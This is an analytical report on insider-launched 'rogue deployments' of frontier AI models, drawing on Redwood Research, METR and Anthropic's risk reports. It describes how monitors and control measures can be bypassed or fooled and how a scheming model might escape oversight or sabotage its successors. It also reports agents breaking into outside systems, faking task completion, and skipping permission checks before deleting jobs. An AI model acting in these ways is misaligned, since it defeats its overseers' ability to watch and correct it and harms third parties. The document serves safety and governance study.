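# Human insiders who run frontier AI models without safety measures

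## What a rogue deployment is and when a human starts it

A rogue deployment is an instance of an AI model running without the developer's safety measures. The term comes from research on how a company could keep control of AI systems powerful enough to do great harm. Hackers could start a rogue deployment, and in principle so could the model itself. An employee of the company could also start one, for reasons ranging from impatience to sabotage.

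An AI model consists of its weights, a file of learned numbers. The file does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips and feeds it text, which anyone with the file and enough computing power can do. Running a model this way is called a deployment. In the simplest kind, a person types questions and reads the answers. A model can also run as an agent. Surrounding software then gives it tools, such as a command line or a browser, and returns the result of each action so it can carry out tasks with many steps.

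Developers usually use frontier models, the most capable at a given time, internally before making them public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the interval at weeks or months. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this practice internal deployment, meaning that a system is available only to its developer.

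Internal and public deployments of the same model can differ a good deal. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a public chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers or change its production systems, while an internal research system might do both. Public versions also tend to be trained to refuse harmful requests and to have content filters and usage restrictions. Some insiders work with helpful-only models, which do not refuse such requests and are used mostly for testing. Delaney and colleagues think these models substantially increase the potential for misuse.

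### Shlegeris's definition

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, introduced the term "rogue deployment" in June 2024. In *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (Shlegeris, 2024), he considers a developer whose model would pose a substantial risk of catastrophe if nothing restrained it. He defines a catastrophe as an unacceptable end result, such as an AI amassing power or somebody starting a war, so a model escaping its data centre does not count by itself.

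Shlegeris defines safety measures as interventions that a developer applies to all deployments of its model, including those that only its own staff use. His examples include trusted monitoring, in which a weaker model that the developer trusts reviews what the stronger model does, and security that makes the weights harder to steal. A rogue deployment is any deployment where these measures are absent.

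The definition was meant to separate two kinds of catastrophe. In the first, every safety measure stays in place throughout, but the measures are not enough. In the second, something goes wrong while the measures are in force, which lets an unguarded run begin, and that run then causes the catastrophe. Shlegeris worries about the second kind mainly because he thinks that launching a rogue deployment is easy and causing a catastrophe is hard. He concludes that, to make the case that a powerful model is safe, a developer must show that while the measures are in place, the AI will not directly cause a catastrophe and no rogue deployment will start. People often leave the second claim to the security staff, but he thinks the safety staff should take responsibility for both.

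Shlegeris also divides rogue deployments by where the model runs. In an external one, a person or the model itself copies the weights out of the data centre and runs them on hardware that the developer does not control. Whoever holds the weights can then also retrain the model to remove its safety training. An internal one runs on the developer's own machines. Shlegeris considers the internal kind underrated. A cap on outgoing data could expose or stop the theft of a large weights file, but it would not affect a model running inside the data centre. However, the developer knows where an internal deployment must be running and can shut down the whole building, though this would be expensive.

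Shlegeris lists three kinds of attackers that could start a rogue deployment: scheming AIs, which covertly pursue goals their developer did not intend; insiders, including very senior ones; and external attackers. Any of them could start an internal or an external run. Hackers who break in but cannot steal the weights might start an internal run and use it from outside. An employee might run the model on company machines or pass the weights to somebody else. Attackers can also work together, and he thinks a spy on the staff would very likely cooperate with outsiders.

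He only briefly discusses why insiders might launch an internal run. Employees might want personal gain or be fanatics bent on terrorism. Senior leaders might use the model in a power struggle against colleagues, critics, competitors, regulators or governments. An employee might also skip a safety step "out of laziness or incompetence".

Developers sometimes use the term more narrowly. In its 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considers a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which the model launches an instance of itself with reduced safeguards and works unmonitored for a sustained period. The report covers runs of less than a few days under a different heading, and this pathway does not include launches by humans. Anthropic counts both a complete copy of the model on its own chips and a client program with specially privileged access to a copy that is already running.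 By the same reasoning, a person with privileged access to a running model could start a rogue deployment without touching the weights.

### Who counts as an insider

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has studied insider threats since 2001 and keeps a repository of incidents under the name CERT. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), the seventh edition of the institute's handbook, defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's critical assets. It defines the insider threat as the potential for that person to use the access, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could harm the organisation. At a frontier developer, the critical assets surely include the weights and the computing clusters, so insiders include the employees, executives, contractors, outside evaluators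 and cloud partners' staff with access to them.

CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, further divides unintentional cases into negligence and accidents. Negligent insiders generally know the policy and choose to ignore it, while accidental ones make a mistake. For example, an engineer who knowingly bypasses required monitoring to save an afternoon is negligent, but if they skip it because they picked the wrong configuration by mistake, it is an accident. The resulting runs could look identical from outside, but training or a clearer interface would do more to prevent the mistake than to prevent the shortcut.

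These definitions fit the AI case imperfectly. Both are about harm to the organisation, but the worst harm from a rogue deployment would fall on everybody else. An executive who strips the safeguards from a model to get ahead of a competitor may well believe he is serving the company's interest. CISA also describes intentional insiders as people who seek personal benefit or act on a grievance, which leaves out people who act for a cause. Joe Collman, a researcher on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised that omission in a comment on Shlegeris's post, saying that its examples of bad intent and incompetence were important but too limited. For him, a central example would be an employee who believes that an unauthorised run is good for the world and can make a fairly compelling case for it to others.

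Research on AI developers can also leave out well-meaning insiders. Delaney and colleagues separate insider threats from autonomous misbehaviour by the AI, and propose that developers report on the means, motive and opportunity for each. Their framework concentrates on intentional or goal-directed risks, so it barely covers a hurried engineer who takes a shortcut, since that engineer has no motive in the relevant sense. The CERT repository would not show how common such engineers are either, because its more than 3,000 cases are all ones in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. A shortcut that nobody noticed, or that a manager dealt with quietly, would not reach a court.

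### Authorisation and intent

Insiders have authorised access by definition, but cases differ in whether someone with the power to approve the particular use did so, and in whether the insider meant harm. Here, a person means harm if they aim at an outcome that injures other people or takes power from them illegitimately, however they justify it. The grid below sorts the main routes to a human-launched rogue deployment by these two questions.

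| | The person means no harm | The person means harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody with authority approved the use** | A test approved with no safeguards; a manager whom a model has persuaded to approve a run | An executive who lifts the safeguards in order to seize power |
| **Nobody approved the use** | Convenience; an unsanctioned experiment; an employee whom a model has persuaded to start a run | Deliberate misuse by an employee, contractor or spy |

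Convenience and unsanctioned experiments fall in the same cell, but the motives differ. Someone acting for convenience wants to finish ordinary work sooner, and the missing safeguards are a by-product. The unsanctioned experimenter wants the run itself, and may skip approval because the process is slow or has already ended in a refusal. Collman's employee with a compelling case belongs here as long as the aim is benign. Conviction doesn't make an aim benign, so someone who is sure that the world needs him in charge belongs in the other column.

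Deliberate misuse is on the right-hand side. It is plainly unauthorised for most employees, but more senior people can more easily authorise their own actions, so the same act by a chief executive may belong one row up.

Runs that a model persuades someone to start without monitoring are harder to place in the grid, because the grid records the human's intent but not the model's. The person may think he is fixing a fault, helping a colleague or preventing a disaster. He means no harm, but the run could still be dangerous if the model was scheming. His place in the grid depends on his job, because an engineer who complies has started an unapproved run, while a manager may have approved one.

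### Where the definition is unclear

The word "absent" in Shlegeris's definition is hard to apply. Collman asked about a case in which one safety measure fails unnoticed while all the others keep working. He thought "rogue deployment" was a poor name for this if the definition covers it. In general, he could not see how to distinguish a rogue deployment, in which somebody has subverted a measure, from a case in which a measure falls short because its designers specified or implemented it badly, which presumably would not count.

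Collman's test case was a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to drop its restrictions. In his example, the jailbreak is so powerful that the monitoring model approves everything it checks. Shlegeris classifies this as a catastrophe without a rogue deployment, since the monitor is still running. Collman thought it just as reasonable to call it a rogue deployment, because the jailbreak has subverted the safety measure, which in a sense is no longer present. He suggested treating as separate questions whether a measure appears to be in effect, whether it is running as designed, and whether it provides the safety the developer wanted.

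Shlegeris replied that he would not count the silent failure of one measure as a rogue deployment. He meant cases where the model ends up running in a fundamentally different system architecture from the one the developer designed. Collman found this clarifying but still saw a core similarity, because in both cases the model becomes much freer to take the many suspicious actions that a catastrophe probably requires. Even a developer that had ruled out rogue deployments could not count on each action giving it an independent chance to notice something, since its failures to notice might be strongly correlated.

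Collman seems right that a monitor that approves everything gives no protection. But if every blind spot made a deployment rogue, the term would cover most failures of AI safety, and for many of them the question of who launched the run would have no answer. The rest of this report therefore follows Shlegeris's reading, in which a deployment is rogue when a person or the model has set it up outside the arrangement the developer designed, so that the arrangement's monitoring never covers the run. If a monitor reads the run but misses something, or breaks down partway through an approved run, a safeguard has failed but the deployment is not rogue.

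A case at Anthropic shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a rogue deployment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many of whom they had not screened adequately.

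On the reading above, this was an accidental rogue deployment, since the traffic ran from the start in a configuration meant for something else and left no log to review. It is a marginal case because Anthropic itself had given these people access to the platforms, and the safeguards were off through an oversight. If the classifiers had been on but had missed dangerous requests, the episode would only have been a failed safeguard.

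Tests that management approves with the safeguards off are also hard to classify. Developers have good reason to run them. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology protocols, and in other evaluations meant to isolate its raw capabilities. If safety measures are whatever the developer applies to all deployments, an exempted test looks rogue by definition, which cannot be what Shlegeris meant. Whether an approved test is rogue should depend on what replaces the missing safeguards. A test that keeps the model isolated, records what it does and ends on a set date has safety measures of its own. If nothing replaces the safeguards, the run is a rogue deployment despite the approval. A properly approved test also becomes one if somebody keeps the model running afterwards for other work without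 those precautions.

If safety measures are only what the developer currently requires, a chief executive could keep any deployment from counting as rogue by dropping the requirements first. The deployment therefore has to be compared with the safeguards in force before the change. Companies do revise their safety policies for honest reasons, and no formula separates an honest revision from one made to fit a run that the executive already wanted. It is some evidence of honesty if the change went through the usual review and applies to everybody. California's SB 53 also creates a written record to compare with, because it requires frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use. But as Delaney and colleagues point out, the law sets no minimum standard for what that framework must contain.

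## From an unmonitored run to a catastrophe

Starting a model without monitoring harms nobody by itself. For a catastrophe to follow, someone with access to the weights, or to a system that runs the model, must start a run outside the developer's intended setup. While the model works unmonitored, that person or the model must attempt something seriously harmful, and everyone who could stop the attempt must miss it or react too late.

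Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer wants to sort a large batch of test results over a weekend. She has access to the weights, so she runs the model with a small program she wrote that keeps no log. If the model sorts the results and stops, she has broken a rule but done no damage. The run could lead to catastrophe if she wanted help with a weapon instead, or if the model was scheming and used the time to arrange to keep itself running. Even then, a colleague might notice on Saturday that somebody was using the chips and shut the run down.

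### Why safeguards do not travel with the weights

Most of a developer's safeguards are programs separate from the model, often running on separate machines. When an employee uses a model in the official way, the request passes through software that checks who is asking, may block dangerous requests, and records the exchange so that people or other models can review it. Other software controls which tools and files the model can use. The weights file contains none of these programs, so somebody who loads it with different software doesn't have to defeat the monitor to run the model without it.

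Delaney and colleagues point out that anyone who obtains stolen weights could misuse the model on a large scale without any of the developer's safeguards. An insider could do the same on the developer's own chips if the run bypasses the official system.

A model's training, including its tendency to refuse harmful requests, is stored in its weights, so an ordinary released model would still refuse many such requests in an unmonitored run. A helpful-only model has much the same knowledge and skills without the refusals, so running one outside the official system removes both the refusals and the monitoring. The table below compares the two kinds of model when run outside the official system.

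| Safeguard | Where it sits | Released version | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Present | Absent |
| Classifiers that block dangerous requests | In separate software | Absent | Absent |
| Logging and review | In separate software | Absent | Absent |
| Limits on files, tools and networks | In the accounts and systems around the model | Only those that bind the person's own account | Only those that bind the person's own account |

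The last row matters a good deal for insiders because a program normally runs with the permissions of the person who starts it. A model might reach one project's files if a contractor launches it, but the same model might reach the systems that train the next model if a senior infrastructure engineer does.

Insiders can also weaken some safeguards without leaving the official system. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that internal users can sometimes rewrite a model's standing instructions, adjust its behavioural guidelines or connect it to different tools. An employee could turn the model towards harmful goals this way, deliberately or by writing poor instructions. But as long as the requests still pass through the official system, they are logged and a reviewer can read them.

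### Why removing oversight is the decisive step

Shlegeris considers it easy to launch a rogue deployment but hard to cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe takes many more actions. To gain power on a global scale, by building weapons, acquiring wealth or winning mass influence, an AI would have to do things that people usually find very difficult. He expects that the first models capable of transforming the world won't be wildly more creative or intelligent than humans. Such a model would therefore need a great many ordinary actions rather than a few brilliant ones, and each action would give the safety measures a chance to catch it.

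Shlegeris thinks that someone who already has access to a model's weights might need only about twenty lines of simple code to start an internal run with a serious chance of leading to catastrophe. Many suspicious actions would still have to follow, but nobody would review them because the run is unmonitored.

Even a weak monitor is likely to catch a plan that requires many suspicious actions. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring has a 1% chance of catching each suspicious action, and that these chances are independent. A plan with *n* such actions then goes unnoticed with probability 0.99 to the power *n*. That is about 1 in 23,000 for a plan of 1,000 actions, but about 95% for launching an unmonitored run in five actions. So a scheming model or a malicious insider has a strong reason to get rid of the monitor before attempting a long plan.

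The calculation depends heavily on the monitor's misses being independent. Collman's objection to Shlegeris, that failures to notice might be strongly correlated, applies here. If a monitor misses the first action because it doesn't recognise that kind of action, it may miss the other 999 too. The calculation therefore overstates how safe a monitored model is, though this doesn't make the launch any harder.

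There is some evidence that people can remove oversight without much trouble. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic and played the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very difficult to do the same, because they do their hard thinking in readable text. A human insider can avoid this kind of detection by planning in private.

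Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, gives the problem similar weight. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, in which he ranks the dangers from AIs that work against their developer, gives top priority to preventing or catching rogue internal deployments. He ranks a model's escape to outside servers lower because an escaped model would probably have much less computing power and no privileged access to the company's systems. The ranking assumes a developer willing to make a considerable effort, such as pausing for six months to reduce the risk. For a less willing developer, Greenblatt would put getting useful, unsabotaged work out of the AIs first, because preventing rogue internal deployments might be infeasible.

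### Ten GPUs for an hour

Rogue deployments vary widely in size. In a small one that Shlegeris imagines, a model has permission to use 100 GPU-hours for a training job and diverts some of them to run itself. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by a GPU, the kind of chip on which models run.) In a large one, a model has taken over the data centre so thoroughly that it can use most of the chips without anyone noticing. He thinks many plausible catastrophes begin with a small one, perhaps 10 GPUs for one hour. Such a run would be too short to cause the catastrophe, but the model could take thousands of unrestricted actions in search of a way to set up a longer one.

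The number of actions a model can take in the hour depends on its speed. Suppose, for illustration, that it produces 100 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) and that each action, such as issuing a command after a little reasoning, takes 300 tokens. A single stream of work then produces 100 × 3,600 = 360,000 tokens in the hour, enough for 1,200 actions one after another. Ten streams running side by side could complete 12,000.

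A person taking one such action a minute would need 20 hours for the 1,200 and 200 hours, or five working weeks, for the 12,000. Ten streams can try ten approaches at once, but each can build on at most 1,200 of its own steps in the hour, so together they are not equivalent to one stream ten times as long. Each stream doesn't need its own GPU. A large model may need several GPUs to hold one copy, but that copy can usually serve many streams at once.

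These figures leave out the time spent waiting for commands to finish. At the assumed speed, the model writes an action in three seconds. If the command then takes another 27 seconds on average, each stream completes only 120 actions in the hour, and ten streams complete 1,200. Reasoning at length before each step would slow the model similarly. Even 120 actions is still a lot of unreviewed work for ten GPU-hours, which is a tenth of what Shlegeris's example training job had permission to use.

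At the other extreme, Greenblatt describes a rogue deployment that uses, say, a quarter of the company's computing power and can tamper with any program in its data centre. He considers this nearly the worst possible failure. Such a deployment could do its own AI research, develop weapons and spoil all of the company's safety work, which would in practice give it control over the company's core operations. He thinks this is most plausible once AIs do most AI research by themselves, because people would then know much less about what the chips were doing. He also says it is quite unclear whether rogue internal deployments, run by either AIs or humans, are viable at all.

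The condition did not yet hold in autumn 2026, at least at Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data between August and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR heard there that research advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. There were signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

### The risk as a product of three chances

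For each route to a rogue deployment, the risk can be written as a product:

**risk = P(launch) × P(attempt, given a launch) × P(nobody stops it, given an attempt)**

The first factor is the chance that somebody starts an unmonitored run. The second is the chance that the person or the model then attempts serious harm, and the third is the chance that nobody stops the attempt in time. Their product is an upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe, because an attempt that nobody stops can still fail if the model isn't capable enough.

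Delaney and colleagues divide the risk differently, into means, motive and opportunity. Motive roughly matches the chance of an attempt, and opportunity covers both the launch and the failure to stop it. The product leaves out means, the ability to do the harm. They expect safety arguments based on a lack of means to be the most likely to weaken as models become more capable. If so, the true risk will move closer to the upper limit.

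The chance of an attempt varies most between routes. A careless employee has no harmful aim, so any attempt would have to come from the model, and a well-behaved model may finish the job and do nothing else, however long it goes unwatched. An attempt is nearly certain if somebody launches the run to do serious harm. An unapproved experiment lies in between, with an attempt more likely if the researcher deliberately provokes bad behaviour to study it. If the model itself argued for the unmonitored run, that is a reason to suspect its aims, although it may only have been trying to finish a task.

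To illustrate the effect on total risk with invented numbers, suppose that a developer has a 30% chance of a careless launch in a given year and a 0.5% chance of a malicious one. Suppose also that the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting serious harm after a careless launch and a 90% chance after a malicious one. If one in ten attempts is not stopped in either case, the annual risk is 3 in a million from a careless launch and 450 in a million from a malicious one, so the malicious launch contributes 150 times as much risk despite being 60 times less likely.

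Careless launches still matter, because there may be many of them. If each of 1,000 careless runs had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of an attempt, the chance of at least one attempt would be almost 10%. However, the runs are not independent, because they all use the same model. The 1 in 10,000 might instead be the chance that this model is scheming. In that case, 1,000 runs of a well-behaved model would be about as harmless as one, but nearly any run of a scheming model could be dangerous, and the developer may not know which kind it has.

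METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to have finished it, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This suggests that a model left alone by a careless employee is more likely to cheat at its work than to try to take over the company. Cheating can still harm other people. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had asked them to attack another company. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the models involved lacked their usual guardrails, and the database they broke into held answers to the test.

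### What agents can do when left alone

The harm an unmonitored model can do is limited by the tasks it can complete. According to METR, by mid-2026 agents at AI companies could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. In MirrorCode, one of the tests METR used, agents had to recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, and they succeeded on some that would take people weeks. They did significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or a good understanding of an opponent.

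METR later found a similar split. The organisation is known for charting the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long people need for them. That length had been doubling about every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated these measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new tests of AI useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

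Some critics think such measurements exaggerate what agents can do in practice. Ramez Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He points out that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier and agents can complete only much shorter stretches of it. He adds that between June and October 2026, the length of real task that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict.

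Naam is probably right that we shouldn't infer an agent's ability to conquer the world from its performance on programming tasks. A covert campaign against a watchful company needs the judgement and stealth that METR found lacking. But those weaknesses are less reassuring when an insider guides the model, because the insider can supply the strategy, decide which results to trust and restart the model when it gets stuck, leaving it the long technical tasks that it does well. The weaknesses protect best against a model acting alone, including one that a careless employee has left running.

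### Whether anybody stops the run

METR also assessed whether a company could end a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

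The conclusion is about agents that act without human help, and it assumes the company is already investigating. An insider could tell colleagues the chips are busy with ordinary work, which might delay the investigation. But an insider also leaves traces that a model doesn't, and can lose their nerve or confess.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was slow to respond to agents in its own approved work. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 8 to 13 July, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. OpenAI conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have led it to respond earlier. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI's monitors missed the attack because they did not run on the tests involved.

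The people affected can learn of an incident even later. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that an OpenAI agent researching public health spending broke into an Australian government statistics site on 18 June. The government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell it. The delay doesn't show when OpenAI found out, because a company may know about an incident well before it notifies anyone. On the assumptions above, ten streams would finish their 12,000 actions within an hour, so a response that takes days would come too late to interrupt a run that short, though it could still limit what a longer one does.

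### Objections to the argument

The argument is weaker if some catastrophes need only a few actions. Shlegeris acknowledges this possibility but knows of no compelling case for it, since AIs would have to be far better at causing catastrophes than at anything else. The best candidate he has heard of is a model sabotaging its successors. The model might need only a few actions to tamper with their training data and give them goals that the developer did not intend.

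Greenblatt thinks that most serious harm takes many actions, but that breaking a company's essential security rules, such as the rule that every agent is monitored, takes few. A few outputs may also be so critical that sabotaging them would be enough to cause serious harm, but he expects developers to identify these easily and review them more closely. A commenter on his post pointed out that such sabotage can also be slow to take effect. Bad training data does nothing until the developer trains a model on it, which leaves plenty of time to find it. But someone needs a reason to check the data, and an unmonitored run leaves no log that could raise suspicion.

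Deliberate misuse raises a different difficulty, because people may carry out most of the actions. Somebody who wants a biological weapon might ask a helpful-only model a few hard questions and do everything else in a laboratory. The whole project is still hard, as Shlegeris assumes, but the developer's monitors would have had only a few chances to notice it. The person might therefore need only a short unmonitored session with the model.

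Other catastrophes could happen with every safeguard in place. Jailbreaks could defeat the monitor, and Shlegeris suggests that models might do the necessary thinking in a code that neither people nor monitors can detect. METR found that the most advanced models relied on ordinary language to reason through hard tasks, which counts against this for now. Shlegeris also worries about harm too subtle for reviewers to see, such as a popular companion model that slowly shifts public opinion, or small errors in intelligence analyses that lead a government into a foolish war. A model could also spoil safety research, which Transformer notes is hard to catch because nobody knows the right result in advance.

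Monitoring also helps less if the developer can't act on what it reveals. Shlegeris points out that a company that promises its customers strict privacy might be unable to stop attackers from refining a jailbreak over many attempts. So preventing rogue deployments would not make a developer safe, and he doesn't claim it would, but it would close off what he considers the easiest route to a catastrophe that takes many actions.

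The most serious objection to the view that catastrophes are hard to cause is that some insiders may be able to alter the training of a frontier model. That view rests partly on the world having survived malicious people so far, but almost none of them had this access. Somebody inside a developer, or a model running with that person's permissions, might plant a hidden flaw that makes a later model unsafe. The later model would then do the difficult work of causing a catastrophe, perhaps inside an approved system whose designers believed it was trustworthy. The saboteur would not need a long campaign and might not need a rogue deployment.

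This seems right, within limits, and it qualifies the claim that catastrophe always takes a great deal of work by whoever starts it. But such sabotage is not easy either. The flaw has to survive code review and testing, and make the later model dangerous in a way its developers don't discover before they rely on it. Delaney and colleagues warn that such interference could compound from one generation of models to the next and be difficult to detect. An unmonitored run's permissions may therefore matter more than its size. An hour on ten GPUs with write access to a training system could do more lasting damage than a week on a hundred GPUs without access to any other system.

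## Skipping safeguards for convenience, by mistake or for an unapproved experiment

People with wide permissions at an AI developer mostly use them for ordinary work, such as starting training jobs, preparing data and testing new models, often against a deadline. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 and a stronger unreleased model "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data. With that many runs, even a rare lapse will eventually happen, so it matters why employees who don't object to a safeguard sometimes work without it.

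### Routine and situational violations

The British psychologist James Reason, who studied industrial accidents, distinguished errors from violations in *Human Error* (1990). People make an error when an action doesn't go as they intended or when their plan was wrong. They commit a violation when they deliberately depart from the practices that keep a hazardous system safe. Reason did not think violations were always blameworthy, since most people who commit them don't want anything bad to happen.

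James Reason thought that violations become routine when people tend to take the path of least effort and their workplace rarely punishes the shortcut or rewards following the rule. Newcomers then learn the shortcut as the normal way to do the job. Safety researchers call a violation situational when circumstances make the rule very hard to follow, for example because there is too little time or the tools don't work. Rebecca Lawton, who worked with Reason, asked British railway shunters, who couple and move wagons in rail yards, why people broke the rules there. In *Not Working to Rule* (1998), she reports that they often gave reasons such as speed, time pressure, a heavy workload and inexperience.

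Both kinds of violation could easily occur at an AI developer. In a routine violation, a team might keep running its small tests with a script written before the company required logging, because nobody has complained. In a situational one, a team with results due tomorrow might load the new model it has to test outside the monitored system, because that system can't run it yet. A manager could probably end the first by insisting on the official system, but that would do little about the second, because the next engineer with the same deadline would have the same problem.

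Companies sometimes respond to a situational violation by changing the rule. Anthropic (2026) describes a small violation from 2024 on its page about its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the dangers of its models. It finished a round of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month deadline because its teams wanted more time to draw out what the models could do. It then extended the interval to six months so that teams would not have to rush. This seems reasonable, since a deadline that makes tests worse defeats its purpose, but a company that relaxes every rule its staff find slow will eventually have few rules left.

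### The compliance budget

Security researchers have studied the same problem in offices. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the personal benefits and drawbacks of complying against what they thought it would do for the company. The drawbacks included extra effort, missed opportunities and the embarrassment of telling a customer or colleague that a rule stood in the way.

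Most people will accept inconvenience for their employer's sake, but only up to a point. The researchers describe this limited willingness as a budget. Each security demand uses up part of it, and when it runs out, people look for ways around further demands, even sensible ones. A new safeguard can therefore fail because people already put up with so many others.

Suppose an engineer starts 15 model runs a day and the monitored system adds two minutes to each. That takes half an hour, and she would tolerate 40 minutes. The company then requires her to prove her identity again every hour, which also takes two minutes each time and brings the total to 46 minutes over an eight-hour day. She is more likely to skip whichever demand is easiest to avoid, and that could be the monitored system, because the software may enforce the identity checks. Such checks are realistic. *Anthropic's August 2026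 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, lists hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts among Anthropic's controls on access to its weights.

Experience can also mislead people about the risk. If one in 1,000 unmonitored runs led to a serious incident, an engineer who had started 200 would have an 82% chance of never having seen such an incident (0.999 to the power 200). She might sincerely conclude that the rule was pointless. Her colleagues, with much the same experience, would tend to agree.

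Seventeen interviews at two companies can't show how large the budget is or how much it varies between people. The interviewees described their own behaviour, and none worked with frontier models. A later, larger study, *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014), makes the general pattern more credible. Iacovos Kirlappos, Simon Parkin and Angela Sasse analysed 118 interviews with employees of a multinational company. They found that many people who could not follow the official policy made up their own version of it rather than simply ignoring security, usually without the security staff knowing.

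A careful researcher at an AI developer might run a model outside the official system but save every exchange to her own folder. This record could be very useful after an accident. But the run is still unmonitored, because nobody else reads the folder. If she or the model does something dangerous, no reviewer will see it in time.

Staff at frontier developers may be willing to put up with more inconvenient safeguards than office workers are, since many of them chose the job partly because they worry about AI. But they are also under strong pressure to work fast, and a person who worries about AI in general may still see no danger in a particular batch job. Making the monitored route the easiest one would help most. In its security plans of October 2024, Anthropic promised its researchers "robust, user-friendly tooling" that gives them no direct access to the weights. A researcher with such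 a tool would have little to gain from bypassing it.

### Unlogged agents on a sensitive cluster

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, which assesses the dangers from its models, has a chapter on failures in the company's safety processes. In one case, Anthropic did not log an employee's use of AI, and according to ai.rud.is, the automated system that reviews internal use after the fact did not cover this employee either. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster, a large group of linked computers, that held very sensitive resources.

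The task involved starting helper agents. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the main agent started them in a mode that skips permission checks, so they could act without first asking a person. They also ran without monitoring. One of them then deleted a large number of jobs, the work that people and programs had submitted to the cluster.

Anthropic discovered the agents because of the deletion, and no monitor had raised an alarm before that. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but says it cannot confirm this because it has no record of what the agent was doing.

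Anthropic has since introduced controls that would very likely have stopped the helpers from skipping the permission checks, but it has not fully closed the gap in monitoring. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's admission that its offline monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on clusters with very sensitive resources, although it is trying to improve this.

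Neither commentator explains why Anthropic did not log this employee's use or suggests that the employee was trying to avoid monitoring. If Anthropic had never set up logging for the account, the employee may not have broken any rule, and it is debatable whether this was a rogue deployment. The run may have been an ordinary use of a system that Anthropic had built with a gap in its monitoring. The employee did choose to give an agent a vague task where mistakes could have serious consequences, but someone else may have written the old instructions, and other people decided whom the monitoring should cover.

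Convenience probably explains why instructions to skip permission checks existed. An agent that takes 120 actions an hour and asks before each one would interrupt its user every 30 seconds. Ten such agents would interrupt every three seconds, too often for anyone to consider each request properly. The user will then either approve everything unread or turn the requests off. This is a new form of situational violation, because one person supervising many agents cannot follow the rule that a human should approve each step. Blocking the mode that skips the checks removes one bad option, but it works only if people also have a better one, such as having to approve only the few actions that could do real damage.

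The case also shows that a person can start a much larger run than they intended. The employee launched one agent, and that agent launched the rest with settings that the employee may never have seen. This raises the chance of a launch, one of the three chances multiplied together in the previous section, because one careless decision can put many agents outside monitoring. Nothing suggests that these agents attempted serious harm. If one had, Anthropic would have had to rely on visible damage to detect it. An agent that only copied files or slightly altered some data would have left everyone's jobs running, so nobody would have had a reason to look.

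One known case is weak evidence of how often such runs happen. Anthropic knows about this one because something broke, and a run on the same cluster that broke nothing would not appear in any report. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an engineer's commentary on the chapter, observes that across the failures Anthropic described, the detection systems it had set up in advance almost never detected the problem first.

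### Eleven months without biological classifiers

In the second case, described in the first section, the classifiers for biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's feedback platforms, and nobody launched anything unusual there.

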